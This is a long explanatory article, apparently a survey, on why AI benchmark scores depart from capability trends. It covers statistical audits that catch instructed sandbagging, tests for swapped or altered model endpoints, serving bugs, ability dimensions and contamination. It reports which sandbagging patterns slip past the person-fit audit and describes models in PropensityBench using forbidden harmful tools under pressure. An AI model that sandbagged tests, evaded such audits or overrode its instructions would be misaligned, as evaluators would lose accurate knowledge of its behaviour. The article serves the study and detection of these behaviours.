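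- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. Its correlation with refusal strictness was only 0.01.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health requests. Its correlation with refusal strictness was 0.65, so the two are related but not the same.

The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. Either way, an average over the eight benchmarks can hide unusual models. A model that refuses nearly everything scores well on HarmBench and poorly on OR-Bench-Hard, and a very permissive model does the reverse, so both can have an ordinary average.

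Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging partly solves this problem. The researchers estimated the models' ranking on the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from only 25 questions per model. The rank correlation with the full result was 0.79 for the plain average and 0.96 after the reversal.

The fitted difficulties also make short tests possible, which is useful for checking a deployed model repeatedly. In adaptive testing, the software picks each question to suit the ability estimated so far. Score estimates for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had 18% to 34% less error when they came from about ten questions chosen this way than from ten random ones, and these short tests cost 97% to 99% less than the full benchmarks. The advantage is limited to very short tests, since at 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

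### Three audits of a single model

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tested whether their fit could reveal sandbagging, in which a model's answers in a test misrepresent its usual behaviour. They used three styles of instruction that told models to be more cautious than usual on 196 HarmBench questions. Some applied to every question, and others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a certain cue appeared.

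The person-fit audit needs only the questions' difficulties and discriminations, not earlier results from the suspect model. The researchers set the cutoff at l_z = −0.87, the 10th percentile of 171 models without such instructions, so the false-positive rate is 10%. The table shows how many runs fell below this cutoff.

| Where the instruction applied | Plain instruction | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
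|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Only after a cue | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every question | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Selective sandbagging is easy to detect because the model's passes and failures no longer follow the order of difficulty. A model that becomes cautious in only one category passes questions in that category that are hard for it, but still fails easier ones elsewhere. When the model is more cautious in every category, its answers look like those of a stricter model, and most such runs passed the audit.

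The paper's claim that person-fit catches at least 80% of selective sandbagging comes from the lowest figure in the first two rows, 8 of 10. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%, so the pooled rates are better evidence.

The cutoff is also revealing. A normal table puts the 10th percentile at −1.28, well below −0.87, which is what one would expect if estimating the ability had narrowed the distribution as Sinharay describes. By taking the cutoff from real models, the researchers avoided that problem. They did have to assume that the 171 models were themselves behaving normally, and about 17 of them fall below the cutoff by design. (What an evaluator should do about a flag with that false-positive rate is a question for the section on tests that separate the explanations.)

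HarmBench is also the only one of the eight benchmarks where adding a floor to the pass probability improved the fit by the Akaike criterion. The researchers suggest lenient scoring as a plausible cause. If the judge sometimes wrongly passes a model on a hard question, the model's l_z will drop even though the model did nothing unusual.

A second audit helps catch runs that the first one misses by estimating the model's ability from 40 questions and comparing it with an earlier estimate. Caution on every question raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units on the θ scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. This audit flagged 84% of the runs with caution on every question, including all those that person-fit missed under the plain and persona instructions. Together, the two audits caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type. Because either audit can flag a normal model,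 the combined false-positive rate is at least 10% and probably higher.

Neither of the first two audits can separate two models of similar ability, so the third compares individual answers. The researchers stored each model's answers as a fingerprint, then collected new answers to 500 questions from 16 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models). They matched each endpoint to the fingerprint its answers agreed with most, which identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries whose answers differed on 8.0% to 9.4% of questions. Each entry's own answers changed on about 10% of questions in a second run, so the two entries probably serve the same weights.

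Fingerprints are much more sensitive to differences between models than total scores are. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in ability for a 40-question test to separate on any benchmark. Those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions across the full set.

A changed answer is evidence of a changed model only if the original model would have repeated its answer. Repeat runs of the same endpoint disagreed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer questions but 25% of TruthfulQA questions, because the automatic judge for TruthfulQA can change its verdict after a small change of wording. In the study's most striking case, an endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from its own results two months earlier on 33.6% of questions. Resampling had suggested that only 2.0% should differ for that endpoint, which would make 33.6% overwhelming evidence of a change, but it is much weaker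 evidence when compared with the 25% typical of repeat runs.

The sandbagging results come from models that were instructed to sandbag. The researchers did not test models trained to hide their behaviour or models that varied their answers to evade the audits, and either might be harder to catch. Matching answers show only that an endpoint still behaves as it did before, not that it runs the same weights.

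### How deployments of one model come to differ

Part of the self-disagreement in that study may come from how the researchers accessed the models. A routing service such as OpenRouter can send successive requests for the same model to different companies. Social scientists are often advised to use open-weight models at a temperature of zero, which makes the software choose the most probable next word each time. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos and found that this advice isn't enough to make results reproducible when a router chooses the provider.

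OpenRouter acknowledged the differences in *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), its announcement of a service restricted to providers with better results on tool calls. Clark wrote that the same weights should in theory give the same results, but differences emerge in practice. A larger sample won't necessarily average them out, because routing isn't random. If one provider goes offline between a baseline run and a follow-up, the model can appear to have changed.

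Numerical precision causes some of these differences, as the gpt-oss-120b services in *Token Arena* showed, and the software that runs the model causes others. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open-weight models on four benchmarks, using five inference engines (the programs that execute a trained model) and a reference implementation. The weights, 16-bit precision, prompts, temperature and hardware were held constant. The largest effect was on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, which scored 78.5% on school maths problems with the reference implementation and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers.

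That 16.6-point gap is extreme. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst software was 3.3 points. Without Ollama, the 16.6-point gap would have been 4.9. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to engine-specific default settings, which users can correct, and partly to small numerical differences caused by speed optimisations. A tiny change in a probability can alter one word, and all the text after it may then differ.

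Total scores also hide much of this. On those maths problems, Ollama and the reference software gave different answers to 27% of the questions, far more than the gap in scores. The engine also affects safety results, and the same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points between engines. Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used. An analyst who finds a model 5 points below trend in a published table therefore often cannot rule out the software as the cause.

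Some providers may be serving a different model altogether. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by a separate team, Zhang and colleagues, of companies that resell access to leading models. In that survey, 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check, and one service sold as GPT-5 appeared to run the much smaller GLM-4-9B. The percentage covers only 24 endpoints from three resellers, too few to tell us much about how common the practice is. The check also relied on the text of the answers, which can mislead.

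### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An auditor who suspects a substitution can treat it as a two-sample problem: collect answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference, then test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function k, which compares two answers to the same prompt:

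MMD = average k within the reference + average k within the endpoint − 2 × average k between them

Suppose a reference model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and an endpoint does so 50% of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.50, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both answered "yes" 80% of the time, the MMD would be 0. The auditor can check whether a value is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the labels "reference" and "endpoint" among the answers many times and recomputing the MMD each time.

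Longer answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token (a word or part of a word). In simulations, they compared original models with versions that had reduced precision or a hidden watermark. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the share of trials in which it detected the change) was 77.4%. It detected a reduction from full to 16-bit precision much less often.

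They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 failed. Most of those services have probably changed since. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, whose endpoints all passed; the paper discloses this.)

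A deployment can fail an equality test without giving worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. A failed test shows that the deployment is different, but not that the difference caused an anomalous score.

Choosing the reference is the hardest part. Wang and colleagues ran five models on their own machines and added system prompts, as many providers do. The Gao test flagged the model as changed in 67% of cases, and a newer test based on word ranks did so in 53%. Wang and colleagues count these as false positives because the weights were the same, but whether that is right depends on what the test is used for. An evaluator who wants to know if a score applies to a deployment should want the test to detect a hidden system prompt, while a customer accusing a provider of selling a cheaper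 model should not rely on such a test.

To separate changes in the model from changes in the prompt, Wang and colleagues compare which tools a model chooses. Their AgentProv test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three different calendars, and records its choices in 20 situations, with 50 tries each. It then calculates an MMD with the same match-or-no-match function as in the yes-or-no example. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the main experiment. It gave false positives in only 7% of the cases with added system prompts, but that figure is based on a small sample of five models.

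*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, keeps the text but compares it with a whole range of legitimate settings. The auditor runs the advertised model and scores every answer from the endpoint:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprisal of a token, the negative logarithm of its probability under the advertised model. H and σ² are the expected value and variance of that surprisal, and the sums run over the tokens of the answer. z is l_z with its sign reversed and tokens in place of questions, so a high z corresponds to a low person-fit.

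Before counting odd answers, the auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores centre on zero. Unusual settings tend to shift all the answers together, and the adjustment removes most of that shift. If a provider sends some requests to another model, individual answers still look odd after the adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with the highest count normally expected under any legitimate setting.

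On 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, the false-positive rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the method detected this with 200 requests in at least 69% of trials for 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. When the company calibrated the Gao test and the word-rank test to the same range of settings, neither detected a 10% substitution.

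Together with Wang and colleagues' result, this suggests a trade-off in how auditors calibrate the older tests. Calibrating to one reference leads auditors to accuse honest providers, while allowing for every legitimate setting causes the tests to miss real substitutions. The company designed both the method and the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful.

*API-TAIL* also reports that its method, with default settings, detected an older version of Qwen in 69% of trials when one provider hosted it. The method never detected the same version on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

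Reduced precision can be even harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a very small Qwen model. On a prompt with many plausible answers, the test flagged 42% of the 4-bit version's answers, so about 72 requests would be enough to detect a provider that used it for a tenth of its traffic. On a prompt with few plausible answers, the test flagged 6%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Results also varied between models. A benchmark with one correct answer per question may therefore be poorly suited to detecting reduced precision, even though its score is what the evaluator cares about.

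An auditor can find silent updates by comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its past ones. The most sensitive method uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that they can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. Log-probabilities vary slightly from run to run, so the method uses statistical tests instead of checking for exact equality. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, so an auditor has to compare text or tool choices for the rest.

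### Anthropic's bugs of August 2025

A deployment can also change without its developer intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to load balancing on 29 August it reached 16% in the worst hour.
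- From 25 August, a faulty configuration on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- Another change on 25 August exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token altogether. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some other models.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month and finished withdrawing the faulty changes in mid-September. It says its evaluations missed the problem partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot check this directly.

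The first fault would be hard to detect from a benchmark score. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer (an invented figure). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 points. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points, which is about the standard error of a 200-question test.

But the fault affected some users more than others, because once the wrong type of server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. An evaluator whose requests mostly went to the wrong servers could have seen nearly the full 20-point drop, while another testing Sonnet 4 on the same day saw none. The first evaluator would have reported a large anomaly that nobody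 could reproduce after the fix.

The tests in the previous part would have been hard to use here. API-TAIL requires the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. AgentProv can use a developer's official service as its reference, but here that service had the most serious fault. Outsiders' best option was probably to compare the official service with the same model on other companies' clouds. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic has since said that it will continuously run quality evaluations on its production systems, which can catch faults that appear only after release.

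## Outliers as evidence of a missing dimension

If a score still looks odd after an evaluator has checked the deployment and repeated the test, the trend itself may be the problem. A trend in general capability describes each model by one number, so a model with uneven abilities will score higher or lower than expected on some tests even when every measurement is sound.

Suppose two models both have a capability of 2 on Ho and colleagues' scale. One has an ability of 3 in maths and 1 in coding, and the other has the reverse. On a maths test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, each has an expected score of 50%, but the first model scores about 73% and the second about 27%. On a similar coding test, the scores swap. Each residual is 23 points, more than twice the typical error of the one-number equation, and rerunning the tests will not shrink it. An analyst who fitted separate maths and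 coding abilities would find neither model unusual.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability probably involves several skills and suggest building multidimensional versions of their equation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) fitted a single component to the results of 14 models on 950 metrics. The fit left a residual of 0.082, three times the median measurement error of 0.027, which suggests that measurement error alone doesn't explain the residuals. But the paper found no second capability dimension in them, because they were spread over many small components. For a missing dimension to explain outliers, residuals on related tests have to rise and fall together across models.

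### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) searches for such patterns. The analyst usually rescales the benchmarks to the same mean and spread, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first. Each later component is found the same way and is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Each component has a weight for every benchmark and a score for every model.

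In the invented table of Models A to E, the first component weights all four tests almost equally and explains 94% of the variance, so it amounts to general capability. The second explains 5%. It weights coding at 0.86 and the other tests between −0.09 and −0.38, and Model D scores lowest on it.

PCA produces a second component even from random numbers. Analysts therefore often run a parallel analysis, which repeats the PCA on random tables of the same shape. They keep a component only if it explains more variance than its counterpart in the random data.

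### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the ECI. The analysis includes only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, it uses the best score. It then fills in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

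The first component holds about half the variance. Twelve benchmarks carry 80% of its weight, and their weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. The second component has a much more mixed set of weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
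| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and very hard maths, than its general capability implies. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, which is why a colleague of the author recognised the component as "Claude". The five lowest are all from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, so the component doesn't measure overall strength.

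In the parallel analysis, the second component was only borderline significant, and the later ones looked like noise. Even this result is hard to judge because missing scores were filled in from each model's nearest neighbours. If a Claude model's neighbours are other Claude models, this copies the family's profile into the missing scores and strengthens the component. If the neighbours are equally capable models from other developers, it weakens the component.

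Several later analyses found little or no evidence of a second dimension. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined a recent set of leading models. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance and was the only one that parallel analysis retained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks, the first component explained only 39%. A second component narrowly passed the comparison with random data, but it disappeared when the researchers used 12 key measures instead.

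These results depend heavily on which tests the analyst includes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. The five included the coding test HumanEval but not the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, whose correlation with HumanEval was only 0.04. Adding MMLU-Pro would probably have reduced the 90%.

The choice of models also affects how many dimensions PCA finds. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method of evaluation, names Epoch AI's analysis among its examples of conflicting results. The team points out that PCA can't detect an ability that all the models in a panel have, or that they all lack, because such an ability produces no variation. Finding only one dimension in a panel is therefore weak evidence that AI models have only one ability. A new model that is the first to gain or lose some ability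 would look like an outlier in that panel, and no component fitted to the earlier models could account for it.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

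AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Both worlds produce a strong general trend, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in. Outliers are a little more informative. In a purely deep world, residuals come from faults and noise, so they shouldn't follow developers' priorities. In a contingent world, a developer that concentrates on agentic coding should produce models with the profile that Claude models have. Epoch AI counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, and I think "slight" is right, because a world with one strong general ability and some extra return to targeted training would produce the same pattern.

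Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. Even that isn't decisive, since training on one industry's tasks might also improve a model's performance in many others.

A better test would be a new benchmark of an unusual ability that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed general capability, that would favour the deep view. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, so they can't be sure which abilities qualify. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which makes abilities look more separate than they are.

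If general ability carries over to new kinds of tests, an evaluator who sees a low score on one should suspect the measurement. If scores instead depend on which abilities the developer has worked on, the developer may simply not have worked on that ability yet.

### Dimensions from other panels

If the second component reflects a real difference in ability, other analyses should find something similar. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran a PCA on the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the three as general capability, reasoning and programming.

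Ruan and colleagues' reasoning component groups maths with coding, while Epoch AI's second component contrasts agentic work with research-level maths. Differences in the benchmarks and models used may explain this. Ruan and colleagues had no agentic benchmarks in their PCA, and their models included StarCoder and CodeLlama, which were built for code and would make programming stand out.

A Bayesian extension of the ECI from 2026 fits four abilities per model in place of one. The expected score on a benchmark is:

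score = g + (1 − g) σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, and each λ is the benchmark's weight on that ability. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score from guessing. Strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another. The four abilities are named after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

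The four-part index also separates agentic work from other abilities, which supports that part of Epoch AI's finding. But it places VPCT and FrontierMath, which both have negative weights on Epoch AI's second component, mainly under different abilities. Weak vision combined with weak maths therefore looks more like one company's profile than a single missing ability.

The names of the four abilities also make them sound more certain than they are. Scores fill only 6% of the table, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the builders assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The legacy ability is based largely on old tests that nobody has run on recent models, so it may partly reflect when a model was tested.

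The assumption about model families can hide outliers. When a new release has few scores, the fit pulls its estimated abilities towards steady improvement, even if they have declined.

### Explaining an outlier or renaming it

Adding dimensions always reduces the residuals. PCA with four components reproduces the table of Models A to E exactly, so it leaves no outliers, but it doesn't explain any of the results.

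The second component in that table shows how an outlier can create its own dimension. Model D alone contributes about 75% of the component's variance, and without Model D, coding is no longer distinct from science. An analyst who called the component "coding ability" and said that Model D has little of it would only be restating the score of 38.

An analyst could check Epoch AI's component in the same way, by repeating the PCA without the Claude models. If agentic tests still separated from vision and maths tests, the component would reflect a difference among models generally. If they didn't, it would reflect only how Claude models differ from others, which could help predict the next Claude model's residuals but wouldn't explain why an unrelated model was unusual.

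Predicting new results is a harder test for a dimension than fitting old ones. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, and found that programming ability drove the predictions, so their components did more than summarise existing scores. The four-part index also predicted left-out scores much better than a one-number version did. Model M scored 78% on one benchmark, 13.4 points above expectation. Because an ability can be invented to explain any single score, an analyst would have to estimate the proposed extra ability from other tests and see if it predicts the 78%.

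An apparently new dimension may also just be general capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor that explains 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six domains. After the researchers removed the part that a measure of fluid reasoning could predict, the factor still explained 76.8%. They conclude that creativity isn't just reasoning ability. I find this less convincing than the small drop suggests, because fluid reasoning is only one part of general capability, and the factor could still reflect the rest.

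The ADeLe Team chose its dimensions in advance rather than naming them after the fact. Written rubrics specify how much of each of 18 abilities a question requires. The team compared these demands with the ability profiles of 15 models to predict which questions each would answer correctly on unfamiliar tasks. The models' AUROC values ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fixed list can't be adjusted to fit an outlier, but it may leave out the ability that makes a model unusual.

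### Safety and the capability trend

Safety may itself be the dimension that a capability trend leaves out. *Safetywashing* measures how far a safety benchmark depends on general capability. The researchers ran a PCA on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first component as its capability. For chat models, this component explained 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

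The table shows some of these correlations. Its last column gives √(1 − r²), which is roughly the share of the original spread that remains after adjusting for capability.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation, r | Spread remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological knowledge (WMDP) | −0.88 | 48% |
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 | 57% |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 | 62% |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | 74% |
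| Behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 | 87% |
| Resistance to one automated jailbreak (GCG) | −0.28 | 96% |

These figures come from models of 2024 or earlier, but they show when a trend is useful. On WMDP, more capable models know more that could help someone make a weapon, so they get lower safety scores. A capable model that appeared to know very little of this would be a clear departure from the trend, perhaps because its developer removed the knowledge or the model was sandbagging. On ETHICS, a low score for a capable model would also be surprising, though it might only show a gap in knowledge. *Safetywashing* warns of the "jangle fallacy", treating two measures as different because their names differ.

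With the GCG jailbreak, adjusting for capability removes only 4% of the spread, so the trend is too weak to identify outliers, as it was for the phone-use agents. *Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark a good measure of safety. Random scores would also have a low correlation.

There may be no general safety trend to use in its place. Wang and colleagues ran a PCA on their 18 models, and parallel analysis kept no components. Eighteen models are too few to rule out a common factor, and the larger study of eight safety benchmarks described earlier found at least two such factors.

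### Propensity and model families

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what models would do from what they can do. They gave 12 models agent tasks with two tools, one safe and one harmful, and told the models not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages that increased the pressure, for example with tighter deadlines or threats to replace the model. The propensity score is the percentage of scenarios in which a model used the harmful tool at any point. Because either tool was supposed to complete the task, the choice depended little on skill.

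Scores averaged 46.9% and ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether this refers to propensity or to safety, but the correlation is so small that its sign hardly matters. Adjusting for it reduces the spread by only half a percent.

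Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability and propensity are largely decoupled. With only 12 models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Still, this panel provides no useful basis for predicting a model's propensity from its capability.

The model's developer is more informative. In the published scores, differences between the five developers account for 71% of the variance, compared with about 36% expected by chance. The table shows the results for the two developers with more than two models.

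| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and harmless-sounding tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |

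Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score under pressure in the panel, but it is only a point above Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the cause of its high score seems to be common to Google's models. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks like the exception in its family, with 3.7% against about 37% for the other two, and an evaluator who tested only without pressure would have judged it the safe one.

The last column suggests that propensity isn't a single dimension either. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name almost quadrupled o4-mini's score, even though the model's instructions still warned against the tool and described the consequences. The same change added less than a point to Gemini 2.0 Flash's score.

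Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so comparing them controls for many differences that a capability trend does not, and can reveal anomalies that are not apparent in the full panel. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a safety score of 0.39, which is unremarkable among 18 models with scores from 0.24 to 0.89. But Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same developer and size and a similar science score, got 0.78. Although the test has only 44 tasks, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

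*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports a gap of about 75 percentage points between the Qwen and Gemma model families. The gap was nearly constant across model sizes, which suggests a difference in behaviour more than in capability. The paper warns against using such gaps to call one family safer, because a different judge or set of scenarios would change the scores. Comparisons within a family are less affected, provided the judge treats all the family's models alike.

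Model families are usually too small for firm conclusions. GPT-4o's 46.1% is 26 points above the average of the other three OpenAI models, but those three vary so much that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Members of a family can also differ greatly in design. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 22.9% on PropensityBench and the smaller, newer Qwen 3 8B scored 75.2%, so neither score is a good estimate of the other. And a family comparison can't reveal a problem the whole family shares. Google's three models look consistent at 68% to 79%, and those scores look high only when compared with other developers' results.

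## Outliers as evidence of faulty measurement

New dimensions and family comparisons can explain an odd score only if the score is correct. Checking the score first makes sense because a measurement error can shift it by far more than the typical difference between models of equal general capability. Rerunning a test is also usually quicker than working out which ability a model lacks.

The larger the residual, the stronger the evidence of a faulty measurement. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of the scores in a table are sound and have residuals with a standard deviation of 8 points, while the other 5% contain a fault that adds a further error with a standard deviation of 25 points. A residual of 13.4 points, like Model M's, then has about a 5% chance of coming from a faulty score, the same as a score picked at random. The chance is 21% for a residual of 20 points, like Model D's,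 and 90% for one of 30 points. An evaluator who sees a very large residual should therefore suspect the measurement first, but a moderate residual gives little reason to do so.

Checking only surprising results introduces bias, because faulty scores close to their expected values go unchecked. The people checking may also prefer one outcome. A developer has less reason to investigate an unexpectedly high score for its own model than an unexpectedly low one. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated an unexpectedly low score for one of its models and found a cause in the test software.

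### Contamination

A model that met a test's questions during training may answer them from memory. If it has memorised a share c of the questions and would get a share p of the rest right, its expected score is:

score = c + (1 − c)p

Model M scored 78%, against an expected 64.6%. For memorisation alone to explain the difference, the model would have to have memorised about 76 of the 200 questions (c = 0.38). The same amount of memorisation would add less than 4 points to the score of a model that could already answer 90% of the questions. Contamination therefore inflates the scores of weaker models most. A contaminated model typically scores high on an old public test but no better than its peers on new or private tests of the same skill.

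The most direct check is to write new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set written to match the style and complexity of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems from 2021. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, and several model families showed signs of overfitting at almost every size.

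With about 1,000 questions in each test and scores near 70%, the standard error of the difference between a model's two scores is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 8 points but could explain one of 2 or 3. If the new questions were slightly harder, every model's score would have dropped, not just those of certain families.

The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate GSM8k questions word for word, which is a sign of memorisation. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This supports memorisation as one cause but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some developers may have trained on problems very similar to GSM8k without including the test itself. (Fine-tuning all the models equally before comparing them can help separate these cases, as the section on tests explains.)

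*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same idea with less work by changing the numbers in existing GSM8k questions. The table shows how much more often each model made logical errors on the mildest alterations than on the original questions.

| Model | Increase in logical errors |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | about 1% |
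| Llama 3.2 3B | −2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | −2% |

Contamination can't explain a negative value, so the last two rows suggest that differences of about 2% can arise by chance. Gemma's 6% is well above that, but Mistral's 4% is harder to distinguish from chance. The method can also miss some contamination, because a model that has memorised how to solve a question may still solve it when the numbers change.

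Evidence that a model has seen a test is weaker than evidence that its score drops on new questions. *DCR* (2025) estimates how far a benchmark has leaked into a model's training and reduces the model's score accordingly. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8k, it estimates the leakage at 36.1%, and reducing the raw score by that proportion lowers it from 59.5% to 38.0%. The formula above would give a similar score if the model had memorised 36.1% of the questions and answered those correctly from memory.

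The adjustment attributes more than 20 points of Qwen 2.5 7B's score to test exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the model making only about 1% more logical errors on the altered questions. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, or it may have memorised methods that still worked when the numbers changed. Still, if memorised answers had accounted for that much of its score, changing the numbers should have had a larger effect. Exposure to a test probably inflates scores by less than the adjustment assumes.

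### Submissions that differ from the released model

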